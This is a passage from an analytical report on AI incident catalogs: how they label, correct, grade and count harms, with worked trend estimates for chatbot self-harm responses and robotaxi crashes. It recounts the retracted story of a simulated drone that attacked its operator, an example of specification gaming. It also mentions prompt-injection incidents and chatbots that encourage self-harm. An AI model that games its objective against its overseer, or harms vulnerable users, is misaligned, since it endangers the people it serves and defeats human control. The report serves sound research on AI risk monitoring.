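| *Whose Risks Count?* | Type of risk | – | – | 0.88–0.90 |
| *Whose Risks Count?* | Provider of the system | – | – | 0.86–0.92 |
| *Whose Risks Count?* | Who was harmed | – | – | 0.76–0.83 |
| *Whose Risks Count?* | Where the harm arose | – | – | 0.73–0.80 |
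| *Whose Risks Count?* | Deployer of the system | – | – | 0.66–0.84 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Entry fits the question on vehicle injuries | 0.56 | 0.69 | – |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Entry fits the question on chatbots and self-harm | 0.68 | 0.81 | – |

The 0.92 is impressive, but it averages over easier and harder labels. The models agreed least on the deployer, which matters for anyone comparing companies. Definitions of "deployer" also differ. When hackers exploited an AI system at Meta, the AIID listed them as deployers alongside Meta. *Whose Risks Count?* uses the EU AI Act's definitions and deliberately ignores the database's own labels. Two teams using different definitions could each reach a kappa of 0.9 internally and still produce different lists of deployers.

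In Mengesha and colleagues' test, the model agreed with people better overall than people agreed with one another. The researchers treat this as a basic check rather than proof, because so few people took part and the model was run only once. They also suspect that the model's labels had leaked, because one person agreed perfectly with the model on the chatbot question. The model's agreement with the human raters was only 0.51 on whether the right kind of injury or damage had happened in the vehicle cases, compared with 0.80 among the raters themselves.

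The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID) and rate 13 types of harm on a five-level scale. The AIID also displays labels that Simon Mylius generated automatically using MIT's scheme. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy*, the tracker's labels match a consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts match each other. The article with the results is forthcoming, and the page gives no kappa. Matching the experts would be a modest achievement if they agree with each other only as well as Mengesha and colleagues' raters did on vehicle injuries.

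The MIT AI Risk Repository's *How is AI harming us?* says that nobody had completed a systematic validation of the tracker as of May 2026. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot with ten incidents, chosen so that each of seven kinds of risk appeared at least once. Ten cases can reveal a very inaccurate classifier but are too few to show that one is accurate, since a classifier that is right 74 percent of the time has about a one in 20 chance of getting all ten right. The claim about expert agreement may rest on a larger study, which readers can judge once the article is published.

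The most worrying figures on label disagreement come from software security. OWASP, a community of security practitioners, publishes a list of the ten most important risks in applications built on language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) had three language models vote on which of 20 categories each of 6,639 incidents belonged to. They then classified 46 AI agent incidents that another OWASP group had collected independently, and reproduced only 26 percent of that group's label assignments. If both groups had used all 20 categories equally often, chance agreement would be 5 percent and kappa about 0.22.

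Lambros and Wilson call the result corroboration on a small set drawn from different sources. The result is better than chance, but it also suggests that labels developed on one collection may not transfer to another. Part of the mismatch may arise because the second set contains only incidents involving agents.

Their hand checks help explain the low figure. Of the incidents the software assigned to prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into a model's input, 93 percent belonged there. Of those it assigned to weaknesses in the databases that models use to look up related text, only 13 percent did. The software confused this narrow category with attacks on a model's data, despite a vote among three models. Other categories overlap so much that people also struggle to tell them apart. A fake political video, for example, can count as misinformation, as deliberate abuse of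 AI, or as the use of images to get around safety filters.

None of the 323 hand checks covered any of the 342 incidents from AIAAIC's repository. Lambros and Wilson therefore did not directly measure how often the labels were right for news stories about harm, which make up most of the entries in the general catalogs.

### Agreement about a report that may be wrong

Two coders who read the article behind Incident 1695 would probably both code the incident as false information in a patient's notes. They would still agree if the patient had misremembered the conversation, or if the urologist had typed the sentence about mushrooms. The coding instructions in *Whose Risks Count?* limit coders to the database records and the articles they link to, and a harm alleged in a lawsuit counts as reported. Coders must support every label with an exact quotation, which makes it easy to check whether a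 model invented something, but not whether the journalist or the plaintiff was right.

Mengesha and colleagues' software receives even less information. By default, it gets only an entry's title, its short description and the names in the fields for developer, deployer and harmed party. High agreement then means that the software and the human raters label an editor's summary similarly. Adding coders will not recover an important fact that the summary omits.

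Labels can also depend on how much journalists have found out. Under the rules in *Whose Risks Count?*, a single fake political video with no known maker counts as "false or misleading information". If a later article names a campaign or a state behind it, the same video counts as "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale". Two coders with the same articles should agree each time, but the new label would move the incident from the study's group of system failures to its group of harms to society. The contrast between those groups is one of the study's main findings.

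The MIT tracker gives a low harm rating when information is missing. Its lowest level, "Negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of the type in question. If an article on a wrongful arrest doesn't mention the man's mental health, coders may all rate the psychological harm as negligible, even if nobody asked him about it.

One labelling scheme that Paeth and colleagues describe handles this better. It covers the technical causes of failures and marks each label as known or potential. It also stores the passage from the report and the coder's reasoning, so that a later editor can upgrade or downgrade the label when new facts appear. At the time, 188 AIID incidents had such labels. Another scheme, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, classifies harms and had been applied to 214 incidents. Its developers repeatedly revised the definitions and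 examples, which reduced disagreement between coders but did not remove it, partly because coders have different cultural and personal experiences.

Good labels also cannot make a catalog representative. Two coders could agree on how to label every robotaxi collision and refused loan in the earlier example, for a kappa of 1, and the catalog would still contain far too many collisions relative to refusals.

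## How errors are found, corrected and copied

Coders can agree perfectly on how to code an article that is wrong, so a catalog also needs ways to find and correct bad entries. The table distinguishes three kinds of error, using invented follow-ups to Incident 1695, the story of the AI scribe and the psychedelic mushrooms.

| Error | Invented example | What AIID editors should do |
|---|---|---|
| A false or unsupported event | The article blames "the computer" and never says that it used AI | Reclassify or remove the entry |
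| A real event with a wrong detail | The appointment was in March, not May | Correct the date, with a note if the choice is not obvious |
| A sound entry that later evidence overturns | A log released a year later shows that the urologist typed the sentence | Revise the entry, and reclassify or remove it if nothing still points to AI |

### How AIID editors handle doubt

Much of the database's protection against error comes from how its entries are worded. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to match their language to the evidence. Editors write "allegedly" when describing claims in a pending lawsuit, or the alleged wrongdoing behind a settlement in which nobody admitted anything. If a court or regulator has formally found a violation, editors state it directly. If people dispute whether a video is AI-generated, the title should attribute that judgement to someone, and a detection tool's result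 may not be enough to state it as fact.

Editors can also add a short note, for example to record that only one source attributes the harm to AI. In *Incident 1074* of the AI Incident Database, Anthropic's lawyers acknowledged that citations in a court filing contained errors generated by the company's model, Claude. The editor's note links to the declaration filed in court, where readers can check the admission. A copy of the entry on a test version of the site gives the lawsuit's name as *Concord Music v. Anthropic* in the title but *Universal Music Group et al. v. Anthropic* in the description.

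When later reporting undermines the main claim, editors should stop processing the story or rewrite the entry to reflect the uncertainty. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a forensic report that turns out to be forged. They say that editors should not keep a confident claim about AI merely because an earlier source made it, and that they may have to remove an entry from the incident collection if nothing still supports AI involvement.

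The guide calls for editors to correct errors transparently, but it does not provide for a public list of removed incidents. Without one, outsiders cannot calculate how often the AIID has been wrong. They also cannot easily tell whether an incident they remember was removed or never listed.

Some corrections can do lasting damage. The database keeps a shared record for each company, product or group of people, and editors merge two records that refer to the same thing. The software moves every reference to the surviving record, deletes the other and redirects its old address. Editors cannot undo a merge with their ordinary tools. If an editor wrongly merged a subsidiary into its parent company, all the subsidiary's incidents would appear under the parent's name. Atherton and McGregor tell editors who discover such a mistake to stop and preserve the affected records, because creating new ones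 could make the problem worse. Repairing the mistake may require recovering the underlying database.

Correct merges also change the figures. Suppose a company has 30 incidents under its old name and 25 under its new one, with five listed under both. Merging the names gives it 50 incidents, although no new incidents have occurred.

### Recording allegations without judging them

The AIID records publicly documented allegations without ruling on whether they are true. An incident title summarises what the sources support and is not a finding about legal liability or technical cause.

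The best argument for this policy is that editors rarely have the evidence to do more. To establish who invented the mushrooms, they would need the recording of the appointment, the scribe's logs and the draft note. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* (2026) says open incident databases hold none of the evidence an investigation needs. Either nobody captured it, or one company holds it, or it is limited to what the operator happened to keep. If the AIID required proof, companies that hold the logs would have a lot of control over which failures became public.

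Investigating would also take far more time than the editors have. They add about 1.6 incidents a day, according to Atherton's latest figures. Settling even one disputed case could take weeks.

The main argument against the policy is that a count of entries loses the word "allegedly", because an untested accusation and a court's finding each add one incident. The AIID has no separate field for the strength of the evidence, so a researcher who wants only admitted or proven cases has to read the entries and their sources. People and companies may also see their names attached to an accusation that nobody at the database has tested.

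The wording of an entry is also not always a good guide to the evidence. The title of *Incident 1145* in the AI Incident Database describes lawyers as "Reportedly Sanctioned" for a court document "Allegedly Containing AI-Generated Legal Citations". A sanction is a court decision that anyone can look up, and under the current guide an editor could state it directly. If editors use "reportedly" for both rumours and court orders, readers learn little from the word.

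Recording allegations still seems the right policy for an archive, because a catalog limited to proven cases would be tiny and years behind. But the objection about counting is serious, and editors could answer much of it by grading the evidence for each allegation without deciding who is right.

### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's report, he described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy missile sites, while a human operator gave the final permission to attack. He said that training had reinforced destroying the sites as the preferred option, and that the drone attacked the operator when refused permission. The story was a nearly perfect example of specification gaming.

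Hamilton soon withdrew it. In an update to its article, the military news site TWZ quotes the society as saying that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed* (Tuquero, 2023) reports that Hamilton still considered the scenario possible but said the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way.

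In *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, Full Fact could not verify which simulations the Air Force had run, but concluded that there was no evidence for the incident as first described because its original source had backtracked. The story is therefore unsupported rather than disproved. The Air Force had an obvious interest in denying it, but once the only known source had withdrawn the claim, a catalog entry would have had no evidence to support it.

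The correction came quickly because, unlike the tank story, this one had a named speaker whom people could ask. Willison (2023) copied the society's account into his weblog late on 1 June, and a news article dated 3 June already reported the retraction. What readers find today depends on which page they open:

- Willison left the quotation in place and added a marked update below it.
- TWZ added its update, but the article's web address still contains the words "went full terminator in air force test".
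- Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* (2023), a record in a documentation archive, opens with the retraction.
- Basheer (2023), in *AI-Controlled US Military Drone’s Startling Decision*, opens by describing a "recent virtual test conducted by the US military", on a page last updated on 5 June.
- TweakTown's *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise* still had that headline in May 2026, although the article itself describes a simulation, in which nobody could have died.

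It is unclear whether the AIID, AIAAIC or the OECD's monitor, AIM, recorded the story in 2023. The AIID's current rules would normally exclude both versions, because a simulated attack happens only in testing and a thought experiment is not an event. AIM would be more prone to this kind of error, because it gives each cluster of articles the most common label among them. If 30 articles described a dangerous test and 12 reported the retraction, the cluster could still be labelled a hazard even if the software labelled every article correctly. A retraction that came a month later would probably fall outside the cluster.

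### Two Nebraska briefs

In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found that a lawyer had cited two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) quotes her statement that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" the relevant section. She admitted that she had not checked the citations properly and could not explain where they came from. The court removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. It did not determine where the citations came from.

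Axis Intelligence nevertheless included the case among 48 incidents in its catalog, the LLM Production Incident Tracker. The entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial but listed generative AI as the system involved. Including the case broke the tracker's published rule, which excludes judgments that identify false citations without establishing their origin.

The tracker screens documents with a text-matching rule and a language model that must quote the source exactly, although editors can also enter cases by hand. Newsroom America could not establish how this case was entered. It points out that an exact quotation can prove that words appear in a source but not that they support the label. The same weakness could affect the Agent Incident Registry and *Whose Risks Count?*, which also require quotations.

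One doubtful entry out of 48 changes the tracker's total by about 2 percent. The doubt matters more to someone who cites the case as an example of AI inventing precedents. But removing the entry would not show that no AI was used. The lawyer's quoted denial concerns the writing of the section, and an AI research tool could still have supplied the citations.

An earlier Nebraska case shows why a denial of AI use is not conclusive. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal that the Nebraska Supreme Court decided in March 2026, the opposing party asserted that generative AI had produced the many false citations and quotations in a brief. According to VinciWorks' *When AI lies*, a justice asked the lawyer, Greg Lake, whether he had used AI, and he said no. He later admitted that he had. According to divorce.law, a family law website, he did so in an affidavit, and the court suspended his licence.

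Before the admission, careful sources had to leave open whether AI had written the filings. Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026) called them "AI-authored", but the court had written only "potentially AI-generated". The headline went further than the evidence then available, though it later proved right. The table compares what Axis's published rule and the AIID's guide would imply at each stage.

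| What is known | Axis's published rule | AIID's guide |
|---|---|---|
| *Prososki* before the admission: the other side alleges AI use and the lawyer denies it | Leave it out | Probably record it, with "allegedly" |
| *Prososki* after the admission | Include it | State the AI use directly |
| *Smith*: the lawyer denies AI use and the court does not establish it | Leave it out | Leave it out unless a credible source attributes the citations to AI |

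In *Prososki*, the AIID's approach would have allowed an earlier entry that turned out to be right. Axis's rule would have delayed the entry but avoided accusing Lake before he confessed. Either approach is defensible if the catalog follows it and revisits disputed cases.

### Copies that miss the correction

Revisiting a case helps only the people who see the new version. On 25 April 2026, ten days after Lake's suspension, Legal AI Governance's Nebraska page already included the suspension, but its page on *Prososki v. Regan* still listed the AI tool as unspecified and included Lake's denial that he had used AI.

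The two pages also give different figures for the faulty brief, one 57 defective citations and the other 22 problematic authorities. Both may be correct, since the brief cited some authorities repeatedly. But a dataset that counted defective citations for one lawyer and problematic authorities for another in the same "false cases" column would compare unlike things, and no later court ruling would reveal the mistake.

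The AIID publishes downloadable snapshots, which do not change when editors correct the live site. If editors later removed 2 percent of the 1,460 incidents in a spring 2026 snapshot, anyone still using it would have about 29 bad entries. These would barely affect a total, but in a study of a rare harm with only 12 entries, one bad entry would make up 8 percent of the data.

Researchers may then add labels to their copy and publish it, so it reaches people who never open the AIID. Removing an incident from the AIID does not remove it from these derived datasets. Their makers can also introduce new errors. The MIT AI Risk Repository warns that the language models behind its tracker occasionally invent details and can cluster their ratings in a narrow part of a scale.

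Copying can make weak evidence look stronger. If one catalog copies a doubtful entry from another, a reader who finds it in both may think two groups checked it independently.

Stable incident numbers are a partial remedy. Paeth and colleagues write that the AIID drew on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program, which gives each known software weakness one shared identifier. A researcher who keeps the AIID number with every copied entry can check the live page before publishing. Atherton and McGregor recommend this kind of check to editors who work from a backup, and they tell researchers who count entities to record the date of their data. Readers can then see which version a study used, but the date alone doesn't show whether its entries have since changed.

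The same problem affects articles about the catalog. Atherton posted a roundup of the AIID's incidents in November 2025 and marked it as updated in March 2026. Two people who cite the roundup may therefore have read different versions, though the date at the top shows that it was updated.

Old copies can also help repair errors. If an editor mistakenly merges two companies' entries, a backup made before the merge may be the only complete record of which incidents belonged to which company. Deleting snapshots because they contain errors would therefore be a mistake. It would be more useful to label them clearly and list later corrections.

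### Grading the evidence

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that collects cyberattacks in which the attackers reportedly used AI, gives every entry a grade. In November 2026 its 289 entries divided as follows:

| Grade | What it requires | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that AI was used and has evidence such as usage records or recovered prompts | 146 | 51% |
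| Strong | A credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces such as the style of the code | 110 | 38% |
| Suspected | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand, or the attacker's own claim | 33 | 11% |

A reader can therefore exclude weak cases without opening each source. For example, the site grades a 2024 attempt to imitate the voice of LastPass's chief executive as confirmed, but a similar attempt at Ferrari as suspected. A catalog without grades would count each as one voice-cloning incident.

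An entry can be marked "confirmed" without an independent check, because the definition lets a company that finds an attacker's prompts in its own records confirm the case alone. Only 57 of the 289 entries have two or more independent publishers, so at least 89 of the 146 confirmed entries (61 percent) lack a second one. The company probably has the best evidence available, but outsiders usually cannot inspect it, and the company may also gain good publicity from reporting that it caught criminals.

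The site helpfully lists the number of publishers separately from the grade. A company's usage records may be stronger evidence than five newspaper articles that all repeat one police statement, and a single grade that combined closeness to the evidence with independent confirmation would hide this difference.

The site also identifies 31 entries whose only source is an incident database. Under its definitions, second-hand cases should be graded "suspected", so these 31 may account for nearly all of the 33 entries with that grade. Labelling them reduces the risk that readers mistake a copied entry for independent support, and helps the maintainers find which entries to recheck if the original database changes. The maintainers admit that some entries will be wrong and invite corrections through the site.

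The OECD's monitor also shows why an event was labelled an incident. OECD's *Waymo Self-Driving Car Kills Beloved San Francisco Bodega Cat* (2025) describes a driverless car that allegedly killed a shop cat called KitKat. The entry marks its summary as AI-generated and separately explains that the software labelled the event an incident on the grounds that the car's use of AI led directly to the harm. Readers who think a cat's death should not count can see where they disagree, but the explanation does not measure how well the sources support the story.

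Grades take judgement too, and two editors could disagree about whether a firm is "credible" or a trace in the code is convincing. Grades would also need updating. When Lake admitted using AI, someone would have had to notice and move *Prososki* from "suspected" to "confirmed". Still, even a rough grade would let users of the AIID separate court findings from untested accusations, which they now have to do entry by entry.

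### Catalogs with one curator

A catalog kept by one person has no second editor to catch mistakes. Readers who spot an error in Krakovna's list of specification gaming examples can comment under her post or write to her, but the entry changes only if she agrees and has time. The links to sources make errors easier to find, but the 2024 copy has no column for the strength of the evidence, doubts about a case, or the date of the last change. If Krakovna deleted an example, a reader comparing two copies would notice the deletion but couldn't tell the reason for it.

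How quickly such errors are found depends on who is looking. On the Erdős Problems site, another user spotted the 1977 solution to Problem 333 within hours, but nobody noticed Armstrong and Sotala's misread column for four years, even though the data was public. Entertaining examples may get even less scrutiny, because readers repeat them without calculating anything from them.

One person can correct a record well with very little work, as Willison did on his weblog. He added a one-line update in brackets and left the original quotation in place, so readers can see both what people first believed and what changed. A spreadsheet could do the same with a column for corrections and a separate sheet that lists withdrawn examples with the reason for each.

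This still requires the curator to stay active. If a curator loses interest, others can copy the spreadsheet and correct their own version, but only someone with editing rights can change the original. Old links would still lead to the uncorrected list.

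## Turning incident counts into trends

A catalog's yearly totals could be a poor guide to whether AI is becoming more dangerous, even if every entry were correct. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the AIID recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55 percent. The OECD's monitor, AIM, reached a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026. These totals are provisional. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which republishes an older version of the AIID series, warns that the figures for past years keep changing.

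The expected number of entries is exposure times the harm rate times the inclusion probability. In each row of this table, that product rises by about 55 percent.

| Explanation | Exposure | Harm per use | Inclusion probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| People used AI more | × 1.55 | unchanged | unchanged |
| AI caused more harm per use | unchanged | × 1.55 | unchanged |
| More of the harm got recorded | unchanged | unchanged | × 1.55 |
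| A mixture | × 3 | × 0.4 | × 1.3 |

In the last row, AI systems cause 60 percent less harm per use, yet the incident count still rises by more than half. The AIID's editors know that counts can mislead in this way. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports Atherton's view that part of the rise in recorded incidents reflects closer media scrutiny of AI.

The total also hides opposing trends. Booth found that reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of harmful interactions between people and chatbots rose. That breakdown uses labels from a language model, and MIT advises readers of its incident tracker to treat such trends as indicative until further analysis confirms them.

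### From a count to a question

The 2026 framework by Mengesha and colleagues starts with a narrow monitoring question instead of a total. The question has four parts: a subject (who or what is at risk), an opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), a risk event (the harm to be counted) and a timeframe. In their main example, the subject is conversations between American users and chatbots. The opportunity is a user seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the risk event is the chatbot encouraging these or failing to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

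Wording matters because this question is about bad responses, not deaths. A question about teenagers who killed themselves after talking to a chatbot could have a different trend, and few cases in a catalog would fully match it. The researchers suggest revising a question if it has many partial matches and hardly any full ones.

The next step is to estimate total harm and total exposure in two periods. The framework ranks the evidence in four tiers:

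1. an authoritative source that measures the quantity directly, such as a crash register
2. an estimate that combines several partial sources
3. a range from experts, where no public figures support even a rough estimate
4. no estimate, where the plausible range is too wide or the experts cannot agree

Dividing estimated harm by estimated exposure in each period shows whether AI use has become more or less harmful, but the result is only as reliable as the weakest estimate. Incident databases mostly supply a minimum for total harm, along with details that help the analyst word the question.

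| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

An escalating harm calls for an urgent response, and a concentrating harm calls for measures aimed at the smaller group still exposed. Total harm can rise even when a harm is labeled "mitigating". If use triples and the harm rate halves, total harm rises by 50 percent.

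Anything else is labeled unclassifiable, including any trend that stays within about 5 percent. This makes the label less informative. If good data showed that use had doubled and the harm rate had not changed, the case would get the same label as one that nobody could measure.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The estimates of 2.4 and 4 million harmful conversations described earlier came from multiplying the number of conversations about suicide or self-harm by the share of bad responses in OpenAI's tests. Mengesha and colleagues' measure of exposure is the number of conversations about suicide or self-harm, which is based on OpenAI's 0.15 percent figure.

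| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.67 |
| Bad responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Harm per exposure therefore fell to about 0.56 of its former level. The paper prints the division as 3/1.7 instead of 1.7/3, but its answer is roughly right. Because exposure rose while harm per exposure fell, the case counts as mitigating. The number of harmful conversations grew, but they made up a smaller share of all conversations.

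To allow for error, the researchers gave each harm estimate an uncertainty factor of 2 and each exposure estimate a factor of 1.5. A program then drew random values around each estimate many times and classified each draw. The published result is 58.6 percent mitigating, 31.6 percent unclassifiable and 9.8 percent escalating.

The model's probability that chatbots improved is above 80 percent, not 58.6 percent. On the published inputs, harm per conversation falls in about 82 percent of draws, rises in about 14 percent and is flat in the rest. The method then limits the combined weight of the four categories to roughly the difference between those two shares, or 68 percent, and labels the remaining 31.6 percent unclassifiable. Most of that remainder is a deliberate penalty for disagreement among the draws.

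The result depends on several assumptions:

- Users of other chatbots discuss suicide as often as ChatGPT's users do, and those chatbots respond as well as ChatGPT.
- The 0.15 percent share, which OpenAI published in October 2025, held throughout both years.
- Failure rates on difficult tests rise and fall in proportion to failure rates in real use.
- People used ChatGPT's default model, and its responses did not get worse over long conversations.
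- Shares of web traffic show how conversations divide among companies, and user numbers grew in a straight line between the published figures.

The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by a failure rate, so an error in the number of users affects both and largely cancels when harm is divided by exposure. The random draws treat harm and exposure as independent, so they don't account for this. Whether harm per conversation fell depends almost entirely on the failure rates, which come from one company's tests of its own product.

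ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic fell from about 75 to 60 percent over the two years, so the assumption about other companies applied to a growing share of conversations. Suppose ChatGPT had two-thirds of the conversations in 2025 and every other chatbot still responded badly 60 percent of the time. The overall failure rate would then be 42 percent instead of 33. Harm per conversation would still have fallen, to 0.70 of its 2024 level, but the yearly number of harmful conversations would have risen to about 5 million.

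An average could also hide a group for whom things got worse. Character.AI, the largest platform for chatbots that play a persona, grew from 28 to 45 million monthly users. Chatbots on such platforms tend to agree with users, and the platforms are popular with teenagers, who are involved in most of the widely reported suicides. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing teenagers and these platforms separately.

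The size of ChatGPT's improvement is uncertain too. OpenAI warns in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that error rates on its deliberately difficult test conversations are "not representative of average production traffic". Clinicians comparing the models found 52 percent fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. The framework's example uses rates of 60 percent for the older model and 8 percent for the newer, a drop of 87 percent. If the clinicians' figure is closer to the truth, and the August 2025 version of GPT-5 performed somewhere between those two models, harm per conversation fell only to between 70 and 80 percent of its 2024 level.

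Comparing whole years also hides a reversal. On the same inputs, harmful conversations numbered about 31,000 a week in January 2024, almost 150,000 in July 2025 and about 29,000 in December 2025. Total harm was higher in 2025 than in 2024, but the weekly count ended 2025 close to its January 2024 level. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier cannot detect a spike and reversal within a period.

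Given these tests, an improvement seems likely, but its size is not well established. Repeating the exercise for 2026 may be harder, because OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones.

### When biases cancel

A catalog's growth matches the growth in events as long as its inclusion probability stays the same, which is why Mengesha and colleagues expect stable biases to cancel. When the probability changes, its growth enters the result:

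growth in entries = growth in events × growth in inclusion probability

The table shows what happens when the true number of events rises by 20 percent, from 10,000 to 12,000.

| Inclusion probability | Entries | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|
| 2% in both years | 200, then 240 | +20% |
| 20% in both years | 2,000, then 2,400 | +20% |
| 2%, then 3% | 200, then 360 | +80% |
| 2%, then 1.5% | 200, then 180 | −10% |
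| 80%, then 81% | 8,000, then 9,720 | +22% |

If the share of incidents that a catalog records rises from 2 to 3 percent, its count grows by half even when the number of incidents stays the same. The same one-point rise barely changes the count in a nearly complete register. Catalogs that miss most incidents therefore most need a stable inclusion probability, but a single diligent contributor can change it.

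The chatbot case shows how much the probability that a harmful event produces an entry can change. The AIID's matching entries rose sixfold between 2024 and 2025, while the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by a factor of 1.67. If that estimate is right, a harmful conversation was about 3.6 times as likely to produce an entry in 2025 as in 2024, or 1.8 times if only entries about individual people count. Someone who relied only on the entries and the exposure estimate would have concluded that harm per conversation had doubled.

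Biases can also fail to cancel even when each kind of event keeps the same inclusion probability over time. In the earlier example, the catalog records half of 100 robotaxi collisions and one in a thousand of 10,000 wrongly refused loans, for a total of 60 entries. If collisions double and refusals halve in the next period, the catalog records 105 entries, an increase of 75 percent, although the number of harmful events has fallen by almost half. Narrow monitoring questions help because a question about collisions alone would not mix the two kinds of event.

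### A change in the crash-reporting rules

Mengesha and colleagues also applied the framework to automated vehicles, where the evidence is much better. The federal register contains 537 reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimate that the vehicles' yearly mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million over the same period, so reports per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5. The classifier assigns a 91 percent weight to "mitigating".

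However, the inclusion rules changed halfway through the second year. Amended rules took effect on 16 June 2025, according to *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the page about the register by the road safety regulator NHTSA. They added a damage threshold for less severe crashes of automated vehicles and ended most double reporting, so usually only one company now reports a crash that involves several. Both changes lower the number of reports even if vehicles are no safer.

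The regulator's page does not give the number of reports the new rules removed. Suppose 60 percent of the year's crashes came after the change and the new rules removed a quarter of the reports about them. Under the old rules there would have been about 1,200 reports instead of 1,021, or 6.4 per million miles. That difference exceeds the 10 percent margin the researchers allowed for the crash totals.

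The mileage is also less certain than the crash data, because NHTSA does not require companies to report it. The researchers scaled up figures from Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of its market share, 49 and 68 percent. Using 68 percent alone, the 2025 total would be about 137 million miles. With that mileage and the assumed effect of the new rules, the rate would be 8.8 reports per million miles, only slightly below the previous year's 9.4.

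Crashes per mile probably fell, because most of the decline disappears only if two unfavourable assumptions both hold. But the 91 percent figure looks too high. Researchers could test this by applying the new threshold to the older reports and removing duplicates from both years.

### Harms without a count of attempts

The paper's three other worked cases, on AI-enabled cyberattacks, wrongful arrests after facial recognition and deepfake investment scams, are all unclassifiable. Exposure is especially hard to measure for the cyberattacks and scams, which are deliberate, because attackers do not announce their attempts and many failed attacks go unreported.

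In the scam case, the trend depends on which measure of exposure is used. Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. The number of American adults online hardly changed from about 249 million, so complaints per person rose by about half. But scam attempts probably grew faster than complaints. According to one industry figure, deepfake fraud attempts at call centres rose by 1,300 percent in a year. If so, each attempt was less likely to succeed.

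A bank estimating its customers' losses needs the rate per person, while someone testing whether people have learned to recognise deepfakes needs the rate per attempt. Mengesha and colleagues wanted the rate per attempt and thought it was more likely falling than rising, but they declined to classify the case because they could not quantify the attempts. They were right to decline, and as a result their method produced a trend for only two of the five harms.

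### Adjusting for delay and attention

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to correct the AIID's counts with methods that health agencies use for incomplete disease data. They adjust for late reporting, divide by a measure of exposure and use Google searches to estimate how far public attention has inflated the count.

Late reporting makes the most recent months look better than they were. For 75 incidents involving automated vehicles, the average delay was 170 days. Mengesha and colleagues' software waits three months before treating a period as complete, which may be too short if other incidents take as long to be reported.

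The correction for attention is riskier. A real wave of deepfake fraud would also increase searches for "deepfake", so a model that attributes the extra reports to attention could remove some of the growth it is meant to measure. The measure of exposure is also weak. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues count the people who have starred eight popular software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, which reflects interest in the tools rather than how often people use them.

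They conclude that their own model and others like it are inadequate for determining risk. Instead, they propose that experts look at the adjusted data and assign each harm to one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". This is less precise, but experts can consider things no model includes, such as a change in reporting rules. The result also depends on who is on the panel.

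### An index for insurers

Insurers want to know whether AI is causing fewer losses per use, much as they track deaths per mile driven. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) builds an index for this purpose. Its incident measure averages four series: AIID incidents involving generative or frontier AI, lawsuits, and separate series of disclosures, such as banned accounts, from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its usage measure combines the numbers of users and messages, the volume of text models process, and companies' spending on AI models.

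From 2023 to 2025 the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting level and the usage index to 19 times, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80 percent. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio for every way of leaving out one or two series, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception left out both the AIID and the lawsuits, so only the company disclosures remained in the incident index. These have little data for 2023, so the finding depends on including at least one of the two public sources.

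Trout and colleagues expect two opposing biases in the AIID's counts. Growing public attention brings in more reports, while individual failures become routine and attract less coverage. They suspect that underreporting "heavily dominates", which would mean that incidents grew faster than the AIID's count. But for underreporting to account for the whole decline in the ratio, the share of incidents recorded would have to be only about a fifth as large in 2025 as in 2023. A drop that large seems unlikely for the AIID, and in the chatbot case the probability of inclusion apparently rose.

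The index's measure of usage may be a bigger problem. Spending on AI models grew 25-fold, and newer models process far more text to answer one question, but people did not necessarily have 25 times as many chances to be harmed. The only comparison within one company pairs OpenAI's content-moderation figures with the number of ChatGPT messages. From 2024 to 2025, the moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12 percent. This comparison is also imperfect, because a company that invests more in detection will find more violations.

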